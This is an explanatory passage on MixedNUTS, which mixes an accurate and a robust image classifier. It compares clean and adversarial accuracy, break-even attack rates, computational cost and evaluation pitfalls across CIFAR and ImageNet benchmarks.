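Neither the robust network nor MixedNUTS dominates the other, but the exchange is favourable. On CIFAR-100, mixing raises clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.87, so MixedNUTS has the higher expected accuracy unless attackers alter more than 90% of the images. The corresponding limits are 59% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet. Mixing also lowers the attack rate at which protection becomes worthwhile. Compared with the accurate network on CIFAR-100, the robust network breaks even at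 27% and MixedNUTS at 17%. (The accurate network has a different design and more training data, so it is the realistic alternative here and not a true undefended baseline.)

MixedNUTS runs both networks on every image. This took 25% more computation than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and about twice as much on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues also trained a larger single network with TRADES to see whether size explained the benefit. It did no better than the smaller one, although they suspect that its training schedule did not suit its size. They did not test MixedNUTS on MNIST, where it could recover very little clean accuracy because adversarial training usually lowers it by less than one percentage point.

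An earlier method by some of the same researchers trains an additional network to set the mixing weight for each image. On CIFAR-100 it reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under attack, so its expected accuracy is higher than that of MixedNUTS if attackers alter less than about 41% of the images. *VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, at 4.27 points. That gap implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which is the earlier method's figure. The gap for MixedNUTS would be 4.31 points.

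Mixed classifiers are harder to test than single networks. The accurate network's all-or-nothing output has no usable gradient, so Bai and colleagues computed gradients on a smooth substitute. When they left the score transformation fully in place during this calculation, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 was 42.97% instead of 41.80%. The higher figure would have made MixedNUTS look more robust than the robust network it contains.

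Later tests by Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, show how much the choice of attack matters. Their combined attack, PMA+, takes about a quarter of AutoAttack's running time and lowers accuracy slightly further. On ImageNet they compared MixedNUTS with a robust network of the same design as its robust half:

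| Attack | MixedNUTS | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.10% | 78.18% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 67.55% | 59.47% |
| AutoAttack | 58.31% | 57.26% |
| PMA+ | 58.22% | 57.20% |

MixedNUTS appears to be 8 points more robust under PGD, but about 1 point more robust under the stronger attacks. Compared with the accurate network's 86.18%, its break-even share rises from 7.0% under PGD to 8.0% under PMA+.

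The remaining lead is surprising, because Bai and colleagues found MixedNUTS about 1 point less robust than the robust model it contains. The two tests may have used different images, or the attacks may still be weaker against the mixture. The second explanation is plausible given a result from Xie and colleagues, who ran 17 attacks on each of ten defended CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. The earlier mixing method's accuracy was 0.99 points lower than under AutoAttack, while none of the other nine models dropped by more than 0.18 points.
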